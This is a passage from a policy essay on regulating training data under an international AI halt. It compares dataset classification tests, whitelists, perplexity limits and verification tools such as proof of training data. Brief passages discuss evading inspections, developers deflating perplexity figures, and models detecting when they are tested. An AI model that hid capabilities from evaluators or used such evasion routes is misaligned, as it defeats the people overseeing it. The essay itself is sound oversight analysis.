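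Both countries exempt published work because they want to keep information from rivals, who can already read what is public. A halt, however, is meant to stop progress everywhere, and publishing a corpus that improves models undermines that aim by passing the gain to every developer at once, including those whose runs are too small for anyone to review. The openness exclusion protects scholars well, but under a halt it would wrongly exempt any published dataset that improves models.

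### Effect: how much the material adds

The narrow wording restricts training methods according to how much they improve general-purpose AI, and an effect test would apply the same standard to datasets. The US government used a similar test in biology in October 2014, when it paused funding for experiments that reviewers could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health, later said that the pause had halted 21 projects and that the agency had allowed ten of them to resume after reviewing them individually. The government replaced the pause with case-by-case review in December 2017.

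For training data, the agency would estimate a compute multiplier and compare it with a published threshold, but the draft gives no figure for the threshold. A multiplier of 1.5 at the cap would be a reasonable starting point because it is roughly the gain from a year of progress in data between 2019 and 2025. Extrapolating from a small experiment to the cap may be off by a factor of two in either direction, so a corpus with an estimate of 1.5 might have a true multiplier anywhere between 0.75 and 3. A threshold would classify corpora with very high or very low estimates fairly reliably, but a wide range in the middle would remain uncertain.

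The answer also depends on who uses the data, since the same scanned books can add far more to a small training run than to one at the cap. For expert tasks, the official instead has to compare scores before and after training and add up everything that one developer has bought.

### The same projects under each test

The table applies a strict version of each test to projects from the sections on books and recordings, expert work and scientific data:

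- **Activity:** restrict experiments on how to choose or create training material.
- **Purpose:** restrict material meant for general-purpose models.
- **Content:** restrict anything on the list suggested above.
- **Recipient:** allow whatever the compiler publishes, and restrict private supply to developers of general-purpose models.
- **Effect:** restrict only a significant gain in general capability.

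| Project | Activity | Purpose | Content | Recipient | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguist records an endangered language and publishes the transcripts | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| National library scans its holdings and publishes the text | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Library trains models to find out which texts help, and publishes the findings | Restrict | Allow | Restrict | Allow | Allow |
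| Hugging Face extracts trillions of tokens from PDFs and publishes them | Restrict | Restrict | Allow | Allow | Unclear |
| AI company scans books it chose by experiment and keeps the text | Restrict | Restrict | Allow | Restrict | Unclear |
| Factory workers film their hands for a frontier laboratory | Allow | Restrict | Allow | Restrict | Unclear |
| Data company writes 2,000 legal tasks for a general-purpose model | Allow | Restrict | Restrict | Restrict | Allow if counted alone |
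| Radiologists outline tumours for a diagnostic tool | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Government evaluator buys exclusive rights to 500 test questions | Allow | Allow | Restrict | Allow | Allow |
| Consortium publishes protein structures, or laboratory publishes measurements of materials | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| Laboratory licenses its reasoning logs to the developer of a general-purpose model | Allow | Restrict | Restrict | Restrict | Unclear |
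| Biologists publish data on what makes a pathogen spread | Allow | Allow | Restrict | Allow | Allow |

No project fails all five tests. The linguist, the library's scans, the radiologists and the published scientific measurements pass all of them. Any sensible rule should allow these projects, and an official can clear them without running an experiment.

The purpose and recipient tests give the same answer for every project except Hugging Face's PDF dataset. When somebody commissions material, the buyer's business usually reveals the purpose, and a buyer is harder to hide than an intention. Hugging Face, however, prepared the PDFs for training models and lets anybody use them. Under the export-control approach, publication decides the case in the company's favour, even though it gives every developer in the world access to 3 trillion tokens. The dataset would probably bring a modest gain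 to training runs at the cap, but small runs could benefit more. An official should decide this case by estimating the effect.

The library's experiments fail the activity and content tests because they produce knowledge about which texts improve a model. The effect test gives a better answer in the Norwegian case, since that knowledge was of little use to developers who already had a good model. A strict official applying the other two tests would still have stopped the study, which the government had ordered.

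The content test catches the evaluator's questions because they are the kind of file it targets, even though the evaluator is not the kind of holder it is meant to restrict. The evaluator's purpose should prevail, provided that the contract keeps the questions away from developers. The pathogen data raises the opposite problem. Four tests allow it, including the openness exclusion, which applies because the biologists intend to give the data to everyone. Only the content list catches it, for biosecurity reasons, so specialists in pathogens should handle the case from there.

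The three remaining cases are the AI company's books, the factory footage and the legal tasks. The laboratory's logs belong with them because they resemble the legal tasks. In all of these cases, the buyer is a developer of general-purpose models. The agency should spend its time and compute on these projects because their effect is uncertain or depends on what else the developer has bought.

### What mistakes cost

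Because harmless projects will greatly outnumber important ones, even an accurate test will produce mostly false alarms. Suppose people in the coalition start 10,000 dataset projects a year, and 100 of them would significantly improve general capability. A test that catches 90 percent of the important projects and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others would flag 90 important projects and 495 harmless ones. About 85 percent of the flagged projects would be harmless.

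A second test helps. If it were as accurate as the first and independent of it, 81 important projects and about 25 harmless ones would fail both, but the number of important projects missed would rise from 10 to 19. Real tests overlap, as the purpose and recipient columns show, so the improvement would be smaller. These figures are invented, but the pattern would hold for any plausible numbers, and it is a good reason to treat a failed test as grounds for a closer look rather than a ban.

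The harm from wrongly allowing a dataset varies a great deal, though publication makes any such mistake permanent. If an official wrongly allows an ordinary corpus with a multiplier of 1.05, the coalition could cancel the gain by lowering the compute cap by about 5 percent. Doubling what a run at the cap could do would take at least fourteen such corpora, and probably more, because their gains overlap and each uses part of the token budget. Wrongly allowing a large set of scored tasks for office work is riskier, because the improvement may spread to fields the tasks do not cover and may need very little compute.

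Officials also learn about a dataset's effects too late. They need a forecast before collection for it to be of much use, but the evidence comes from training a model on the finished dataset, and a later invention may change the answer. The Protein Data Bank became far more valuable when AlphaFold2 arrived, though its older entries hadn't changed. Officials who approve a dataset early therefore can't guarantee that it will always be harmless, and those who refuse one early may be guessing.

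Mistakes that come from being too strict are harder to see. An official who approves a dangerous dataset may face an inquiry, while one who refuses a dictionary will probably never hear about it. The linguist loses the recordings, and the public never learns what it missed. Before any ruling, applicants also drop projects that look hard to explain, so the number of refusals understates the harm. An agency could get a rough idea of this effect by counting how many scholars ask about the boundary and then abandon the work.

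### Freedom or review by default

Under a default of freedom, anyone may build a dataset unless the agency has given a reason to stop. Most datasets are harmless, and if permission were required, few librarians would know they needed it. American case law also offers some support. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the constitutional protection of speech extends to encryption source code, and a collection of books or interviews is more obviously speech than code is. Scher and colleagues list a risk of authoritarianism among the downsides of their agreement, and requiring scholars to have a licence to transcribe would add to that risk.

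The best objection to the case for freedom is that this case relies on correcting mistakes afterwards. Once a dataset is published, the only correction left is to lower the cap for everyone, and the agency may not learn that the dataset exists until a developer has trained on it.

When review is the default, the check happens before anyone makes a mistake. Scher and colleagues argue similarly for a conservative limit on compute, because nobody knows how large a training run has to be before it becomes dangerous, and they think the harm from setting the limit too high would be massive. Someone who shares their view of the risk could argue for the same caution with data, since nobody knows which dataset will turn out to matter.

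However, reviewing every project would overwhelm the agency. Thousands of requests about material such as parish registers would delay review of the few important contracts, and a developer running a secret project would not apply at all. The analogy with compute is also imperfect. Few people outside AI need 10^24 FLOP, so a conservative cap inconveniences a small group, whereas a conservative rule on data would affect anyone who digitizes documents or records speech.

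The argument against requiring review by default seems to me stronger for ordinary data collection, while the argument against allowing work by default seems stronger for material that a supplier makes to order for general-purpose models. Fewer suppliers do that work, they know who their customers are, and one mistake could matter more. It makes sense to allow gathering existing material and measuring the world by default, and to require review by default for scored tasks and worked reasoning sold to the developer of a general-purpose model.

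European merger law shows how to keep review from becoming a ban in practice. Companies must notify the European Commission before completing a merger, but only if their turnover exceeds certain thresholds. The Commission normally has 25 working days to make a first decision, and if it misses the deadline the merger counts as approved. An AI agency could likewise review only contracts above a minimum value, set itself a deadline, and treat a contract as approved if it misses that deadline. The minimum would have to apply to each developer's total purchases, or suppliers would split their contracts to stay below it.

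### An order for the tests

The tests work better in sequence than as rivals. An official could apply them as follows.

1. **Activity.** Separate any experiments on how training data affects models from the dataset itself. Judge the experiments as AI research under Article VIII, and let the collection continue through the remaining steps.
2. **Content.** Check the material against the published list. Send dangerous pathogen data to biosecurity specialists. Note whether anything else is on the list.
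3. **Purpose.** Find out what the material is for, using the contract, the name of whoever specified it, and its type and quantity. If it has a purpose other than training a general-purpose model and is not on the list, approve it and stop.
4. **Recipient.** If the material is on the list but has another purpose, such as testing models, approve it on condition that it stays with named recipients. If it is going to the developer of a general-purpose model, or if its makers intend it for such models and will publish it, continue.
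5. **Effect.** Estimate the gain, including whatever else the same developer has bought, and at more than one run size. Restrict the project only if the total is significant.

The first four steps need little more than the project plan, the contract and a sample of the files, so an official could finish them in days. The fifth, an ablation, takes weeks. The linguist, the library, the radiologists and the protein consortium would need no testing beyond the third step. The evaluator would finish at the fourth, subject to a condition. The AI company's books, the PDFs, the footage, the legal tasks and the logs would go on to the fifth.

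This order also fits the narrow wording, which makes the gain the legal standard. Purpose, content and recipient are only signs that a gain is likely, and an official who banned a project on those grounds alone would go beyond the text. The exception is a corpus designed to evade the compute thresholds, because the narrow wording makes that design itself a ground for restriction. An official who finds evidence of it at the third step need not wait for an ablation.

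The main objection is that a dishonest applicant could leave the queue early by describing a training corpus as a scholarly one. The check on type and quantity would catch crude attempts, but a company could quietly fund a university to digitize exactly the textbooks it wanted. Asking who wrote the list of books, and when, would make that harder, though some cases would still get through. I think this is acceptable, since an official who distrusted every scholarly description would have to run an ablation on each library in the coalition.

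Under the broad wording, the fifth step cannot clear anyone, because any gain is enough to restrict a project. The official would have to rely on the first four steps and the treaty's stated purpose of preventing advances at the frontier. That would work for projects cleared by the fourth step. For the rest, the official would have almost no discretion, and a data company's first small contract would be as restricted as its fiftieth.

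## Limiting the use of datasets, and checking that limits are kept

The five tests all apply to a dataset while somebody is building it. Governments could instead leave data collection unrestricted and regulate which data developers train on. Officials would then review a dataset only when a developer wanted to train a large model on it. Data improves a model only through training, so a rule about use applies where the harm would occur.

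The November agreement already requires developers to report their training data before a monitored run, but it gives inspectors no rule for deciding which data to refuse.

### Approved methods and approved datasets

The agreement does have such a rule for methods. Scher and colleagues would have the Coalition Technical Body keep an AI Technique Whitelist, and any run above 10^22 FLOP could use only the techniques on it. Inspectors would read the training code and refuse any unfamiliar method, since it would suggest that somebody had been doing Restricted Research. They would not need to work out how much the method helped.

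The whitelist covers data poorly. A new program for filtering web pages is arguably a technique, but the draft tells inspectors to check the training code. Developers normally filter their text before training starts, so this check would normally miss the program. On the natural reading, a new corpus is not a technique.

The coalition could extend the list to datasets. It would register the datasets that existed on a chosen date and store a cryptographic fingerprint of each one, a short string computed from its contents that comes out different if anyone alters the file. Inspectors would compare the developer's files with the register and reject any that weren't in it, without having to decide whether a project was scholarship.

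A fixed list would slow progress less than it might seem. Developers could keep improving their selection from the registered web text for years, since a training run at the cap can use less than 1 percent of it. To prevent this, the coalition would have to approve specific finished mixes with fixed proportions.

The list would also favour whoever held a large private collection on the chosen date. New models would lack recent news, laws and medical guidance, although a chatbot can look up current documents when it answers a question, without changing its parameters. Some harmless work, such as repeating the Norwegian library's experiments with newly scanned newspapers, would need an exception.

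A list that the coalition can add to would work better. Each addition would bring back the problem of classification, and either the United States or China could veto an addition. But officials would only have to classify corpora that somebody wanted to use in a large run, so they would never have to classify most parish registers and dictionaries.

### Ceilings on code and on machine-written text

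Scher suggests limiting the subject matter of training data to prevent the development of models that can do AI research themselves. An agreement might require that code make up no more than 5 percent of a model's training data, and that the finished model score below some threshold on tests of AI research. Inspectors would establish what data the developer had used, and software would separate the code from the rest.

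Scher gives 5 percent as an example and cites no experiment to support it. A training run at the cap could still use about 90 billion tokens of code. The boundary between code and prose is also unclear, since programming textbooks and forum answers mix the two. If the software mistook 2 percent of ordinary prose for code, these mistakes alone would use up nearly two-fifths of the allowance.

A limit on the share of tokens also misses expert-written programming tasks, which add almost nothing to the token count. The threshold on test scores should catch a model trained on them, but Scher concedes that nobody can currently put an upper bound on what a model can do. Evaluators can show only that the model failed with the prompts and extra training they tried.

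The ceiling would be more useful as a condition for an exemption. The draft allows larger runs for medical technology, and a model that reads scans or predicts protein structures needs little code in its training data. A developer who asked for the exemption and wanted to include 300 billion tokens of code would have to explain why.

Limits on machine-written text would affect scholars even less. Scher mentions restricting how much of this text a corpus may contain or which models may write it, with inspectors using software that detects AI-written text. Scanned books and recorded interviews would pass easily. Such limits would also close a large gap, because existing models could otherwise keep writing training material during a halt.

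Machine-written text is hard to detect reliably, especially after a person has edited it. Many recent web pages contain chatbot writing, so a developer could break a limit on machine-written training text without knowing it. Reinforcement learning is a harder problem because the tokens a model learns from at that stage are mostly its own attempts, so a strict limit would effectively ban it. If the rule exempted a model's own attempts, inspectors would have to separate them from text that a stronger model had written. Restricting which models may write training text seems easier to enforce, if those models run on monitored chips that keep a log.

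Either rule would raise the price of human work. A developer who could not generate practice problems would buy more of them from data companies, and the case for restricting data collection is strongest for those purchases. A limit on machine-written text therefore makes sense only alongside some control over expert tasks.

### Keeping valuable data secret

Scher suggests that AI companies guard their most valuable data. This does not require anyone to classify a scholar's work, because it applies to material that companies already keep private. The hope is that a secret project would have to start with whatever is public, which might be several months behind.

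Secrecy would do nothing about corpora that anyone can download, such as Harvard's books. Private data is also easy to steal. The written part of Mercor's 1,928 tasks would take up roughly 20 megabytes, about the size of a few phone photographs. Copied websites and grading software are larger, but Scher doubts that corporate security could withstand a well-resourced state. Secrecy would also keep good tasks from the academics and evaluators who check developers' claims.

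### Lowering the cap as data improves

The coalition could also ignore individual datasets and lower the compute cap each year to offset improvements in data. Under the draft, the Coalition Technical Body would evaluate models trained with between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, which would provide some evidence of how fast they were improving. The table assumes that data improves 1.51-fold a year, the rate measured between 2019 and 2025, and that the coalition lowers the cap enough to cancel the whole gain.

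| Years into the halt | Compute cap (FLOP) | Reporting threshold (FLOP) | Time for sixteen H100 chips to reach the reporting threshold | Share of a capped run that a million scanned books would fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 10^22 | 7.3 days | 5.5% |
| 1 | 6.6 × 10^23 | 6.6 × 10^21 | 4.8 days | 6.7% |
| 3 | 2.9 × 10^23 | 2.9 × 10^21 | 2.1 days | 10% |
| 5 | 1.3 × 10^23 | 1.3 × 10^21 | 22 hours | 15% |

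This method offsets every measured gain, including gains from datasets that nobody reported to the agency. It places no burden on librarians, but it does burden people who train small models. By the fifth year, for example, TypewriterLM, the model of English from before 1913, would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors.

Lowering the cap to make up for better data also stops working if progress is fast. If data and algorithms together improved sixfold a year, the cap would have to fall to about 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP after five years, which sixteen chips can reach in a little over two hours. The draft's monitoring does not cover groups of chips that small, so the cap would be unenforceable. Lowering the cap can therefore work only if something else holds back the rest of AI research.

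As a side effect, a shrinking cap reduces the token budget, so a corpus of fixed size fills more of it (last column of the table) and individual collections matter more as the halt goes on. Expert tasks would still escape, because Mercor's training run was below even the fifth year's reporting threshold.

A different reporting trigger would help with expert tasks. The draft bases reporting on FLOP, but it could also require a report whenever anyone further trains one of the 50 to 100 most powerful existing models, however little compute they use. Many of those models are free to download and can be trained on a small group of chips, so the rule would mainly constrain companies that intend to obey the law, but those companies are also the data companies' main customers.

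### Limits on measured capability

A limit on capability itself needs an agreed measure, and in November 2026 OpenAI proposed perplexity. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should compare their models by perplexity and base shared safety standards on it.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing between two equally likely ones. The logarithm of perplexity is the loss that engineers use to compare corpora. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), Pachocki gives log-perplexities of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and writes that a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the perplexities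 are about 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of around 0.68 to 0.70.

Under the proposal, developers would agree on common limits and would not cross one until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a set milestone. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on November 30 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, argued more broadly for limits on how far AI may surpass people, with safeguards required before each step up. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the limits could loosen as confidence in safety techniques grew. OpenAI wants to pace development, but a treaty could use the same measure to halt it by keeping the limit fixed.

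A limit on how well a model predicts test text takes account of data without anyone having to classify it. Adding a corpus counts toward the limit only to the extent that it improves those predictions, whether the corpus came from a library, a data company or another model.

How much a corpus counts depends on the test text, because new data lowers perplexity mainly on text that resembles it. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that OpenAI's figures come from computer code that its models had not trained on. On that test, 100 billion new tokens of code would probably lower perplexity noticeably, while the same amount of court transcripts would hardly change it. Whoever picks the test text therefore decides which datasets matter, so the agency would still be classifying data, though only once instead of for every project.

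A mixed test would be fairer but less sensitive. Suppose it gave equal weight to twenty subjects, and a new corpus lowered the loss on one of them by 0.1. The average loss would fall by only 0.005, less than three months of progress at the pace of OpenAI's models from 2022 to early 2026. The test would rightly allow a dictionary of an endangered language, but it would also allow data on dangerous pathogens, which would still need its own review.

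Companies would also need a common test. Each currently measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that different tokenizers give different scores and that OpenAI admits to having only a small amount of held-out text. An agency could correct for differences between tokenizers by measuring loss per character. If it later had to replace the test text, it might be able to convert the old limit to the new text, because *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (2024) reports that simple curves relate a model's loss on one text to its loss on another, and that they hold for training sets as different as pure code and no code.

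Kaplan replied on December 4 that loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The most important drawback for datasets is that loss does not account for reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pre-training loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. According to Lorica's summary, Kaplan expects that a limit on pre-training would give laboratories a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and that they could use the waiting time to find better ways to train.

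OpenAI's own figures support the objection. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little in perplexity, so nearly all of the company's progress in that period came from post-training. A limit based on perplexity would therefore count a library's scans, which add little, and miss most of the effect of expert-written tasks.

Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity misses advances outside pre-training. According to Larsen, Lifland and Westover's *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), he also lists the difficulty of comparing laboratories, perplexity's weak connection to tests of particular abilities, and the problem that nobody knows how low perplexity can go. Larsen and colleagues think the limit would do some good but prefer other ways of pacing development, partly because developers could manipulate the perplexity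 figure. Under a limit, developers would be tempted to make a model look worse than it is, and evaluators have much less practice in catching that than in catching the usual inflated benchmark results.

Testing the finished model's capabilities would fill the gap that post-training leaves, but these tests are becoming less reliable. METR found in November that abilities relevant to AI research are improving quickly and getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Scher adds that models increasingly detect when they are being tested.

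Perplexity could still be useful under the November agreement. The Coalition Technical Body may ask for checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) and may order a pause if it sees worrying capabilities. Inspectors could measure perplexity on each checkpoint and stop the run when it reaches an agreed figure. Better data would then only let developers reach the same limit with less compute. That would become a problem if runs below 10^22 FLOP, where nobody takes checkpoints, could reach the limit too.

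### Stockpiles

If governments regulate only the use of datasets, developers may lawfully collect data throughout a halt and train on all of it the day the halt ends. Finke raises the general problem that, under an agreement with a fixed expiry date, developers confident that governments would not renew it could spend the remaining time preparing a larger effort. Governments might then have to amend the limits to cover these preparations, which would make the agreement harder to enforce.

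Data is unusually easy to prepare in this way, because storage is cheap and old books remain useful. The compute cap also makes the value of data harder to see, because a corpus that adds nothing to a run at the cap might be useful in a much larger run after the halt. Expert tasks lose their value sooner, since a later model that always passes a task learns nothing from it.

The November agreement's Executive Council may limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, so that no country can stockpile them and then leave the agreement. The agreement has no such rule for data, and an equivalent one would be hard to accept because it would mean limiting how many books libraries may digitize.

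The coalition could instead account for the stockpiled data when it ends the halt. Finke envisages raising the cap gradually, and the coalition could make each increase smaller to allow for the data that had built up. If better data had together multiplied effective compute by 8 by the end of a five-year halt, and the coalition wanted to allow a tenfold increase overall, it would raise the cap by a factor of only 1.25. To measure the gain from data, the agency would have to train small models on the best material then available, so it would need to know what developers held. It would be reasonable to require developers to declare large stocks of scored tasks and environments, since only a few companies own them and they have little scholarly use.

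Stockpiles of data matter more if a country leaves without warning. Finke recommends four months' notice, based on the fastest anyone has built a frontier data center. A stockpile doesn't speed up construction for a country that still has to build one. But the draft lets existing data centers stay open to run existing models, so a country might have both the chips and the data on the day it left.

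### What inspectors can check

Inspectors have little chance of observing data collection itself, because scanning and cleaning text takes few AI chips and bulk orders for books look like ordinary trade. Scher lists 28 ways of checking that people obey research restrictions. Most concern researchers, chips or program code, and only one is a direct review of training data.

That review starts with the report the developer files before a large run. A run at the cap uses about 1.35 trillion words, which would take one person more than 10,000 years to read without stopping, so inspectors would rely on software and samples. If they drew 10,000 passages of equal length at random and labelled them correctly, they could estimate the share of code to within about half a percentage point. The same sample would almost certainly miss a set of expert tasks the size of Mercor's, which would make up about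 one token in every 360,000. Inspectors can therefore use a sample to check a ceiling on a whole category, but not to rule out a small, valuable addition.

A review also proves nothing if the developer trains on different data. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a check called proof of training data. The developer commits in advance to the random numbers that will shuffle the data, and afterwards hands over a transcript of the run, which includes the data in order, the code and a series of checkpoints. An inspector can rerun part of the training from one checkpoint and see whether it leads to the next. Another check, which takes less computation, relies on models briefly predicting text unusually well just after training on it. If the transcript places a batch of text shortly before a checkpoint, the model at that checkpoint should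 show this effect on that batch.

The chance of catching a false transcript depends on how much of it is false. Suppose an inspector divides a run into 100 stretches and repeats five. If the developer falsified ten stretches, the inspector has about a 42 percent chance of repeating at least one of them. If the developer falsified only one, the chance is 5 percent, so small additions are again the hardest to find. Repeating stretches also uses compute on monitored chips, although the November agreement already lists repeating declared work among its possible checks.

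Different chips round numbers slightly differently, so an honest repeat of a training run may not exactly match the original. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) controlled the rounding and reproduced training runs exactly on three types of Nvidia chip, but with models far smaller than a run at the cap would produce. Scher judged in 2026 that methods for verifying training data still needed research before anyone could rely on them. Until then, a reviewer can establish that the declared data is acceptable but can't confirm that the developer used it.

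Advance registration is much simpler. Scher proposes that organizations whose work is close to Restricted Research submit their plans before they begin. Software could screen most plans quickly, so registration need not be as slow as the ethics boards that review experiments on people. It mainly prevents accidental violations. It also makes deliberate violators easier to prosecute, because they must have either misled the agency or failed to register, and it is hard to do either innocently. Registration does not solve the problem of predicting what a dataset will add. It would need no new technology if it applied only to material that companies make to order for general-purpose models.

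Data companies could keep auditable records of who bought which tasks, how many and when. Scher suggests that high-risk organizations keep similar records of their own work and hand over selected ones on request, perhaps with a cryptographically signed ledger that nobody can rewrite later. An inspector would compare a supplier's deliveries with the data the customer declared. The records would also let the agency add up one developer's purchases from all suppliers, and it needs that total to judge fifty small contracts together. Scher considers record-keeping easier to introduce than permanent auditors but weaker as evidence. Vendor records cannot cover material that a developer's own staff wrote, or show that a customer trained on what it bought.

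Whistleblowers are the best way to learn about undeclared work, and governments could start protecting them immediately. The November agreement covers suppliers and contractors as well as employees. It cancels any confidentiality agreement that would stop them from reporting a violation, bans retaliation, and offers asylum to them and their families. Scher also proposes paying whistleblowers, citing the American securities regulator, which gives informants between 10 and 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Data companies use many contractors, so data work has many potential witnesses. But a contractor often doesn't know which model the work is for, so a report would usually be a reason to investigate rather than proof of a violation.

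Evaluators can also look for models that are more capable than their declared compute and data would explain. Scher regards an unexplained gain only as a reason to investigate further, because nobody can reliably predict how capable a given training run should make a model.

None of these measures would affect a secret data center, which Scher calls the most difficult challenge. A covert project could still train on any public corpus. Banning collection would not help much either, because trillions of tokens are already in circulation.

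### Surveillance and trade secrets

Scher warns that, without safeguards, a government could use these methods to carry out political repression, suppress legitimate research or spy on its citizens. Scher and colleagues address a similar objection in the November agreement. They concede that a state could abuse the tracking of researchers and the monitoring of training, but think the present course is worse, because whoever built an obedient superintelligence might gain power that nobody could check. They also note that governments already run extensive surveillance and inspect nuclear plants, and suggest safeguards such as multilateral control, narrow legal powers and openness about how officials use them.

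The comparison with superintelligence will persuade only readers who think it is likely to arrive soon. For data, regulating use is a better reply because it focuses monitoring on data centers and a few suppliers and leaves most libraries and linguists alone. Still, if a university trained a large speech model on interviews with refugees, its report would give American and Chinese inspectors access to the recordings. Even if that access were supervised, a witness who fled either country might reasonably want the recordings left out. An agency could let software examine such files and reveal only whether they met the rules, as Scher proposes for program code. Inspectors would then have to trust that the software worked and that the developer had run it every time.

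Companies have a similar worry about competitors, and the draft requires the coalition to protect commercial secrets. Developers also seem willing to show outsiders more than they did a few years ago. Pachocki wrote that publishing OpenAI's perplexity figures would show rivals more clearly where the company stood, but that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announces a plan to embed evaluators from several outside organizations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessors.

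METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how such access can work. METR examined confidential evidence and was free to publish its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose the removals and whether its findings depended on the removed evidence, and it printed a table of what it could and could not discuss. Outsiders could see METR's conclusions and how much of the supporting evidence was missing, but they could not check the conclusions themselves.

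A treaty would require more of a company than METR did. METR is an American organization that Anthropic invited in, whereas the draft would have American and Chinese government inspectors examine training data held by each other's developers. Neither government is likely to accept that for its most valuable data unless software can check a file without revealing anything else about it.
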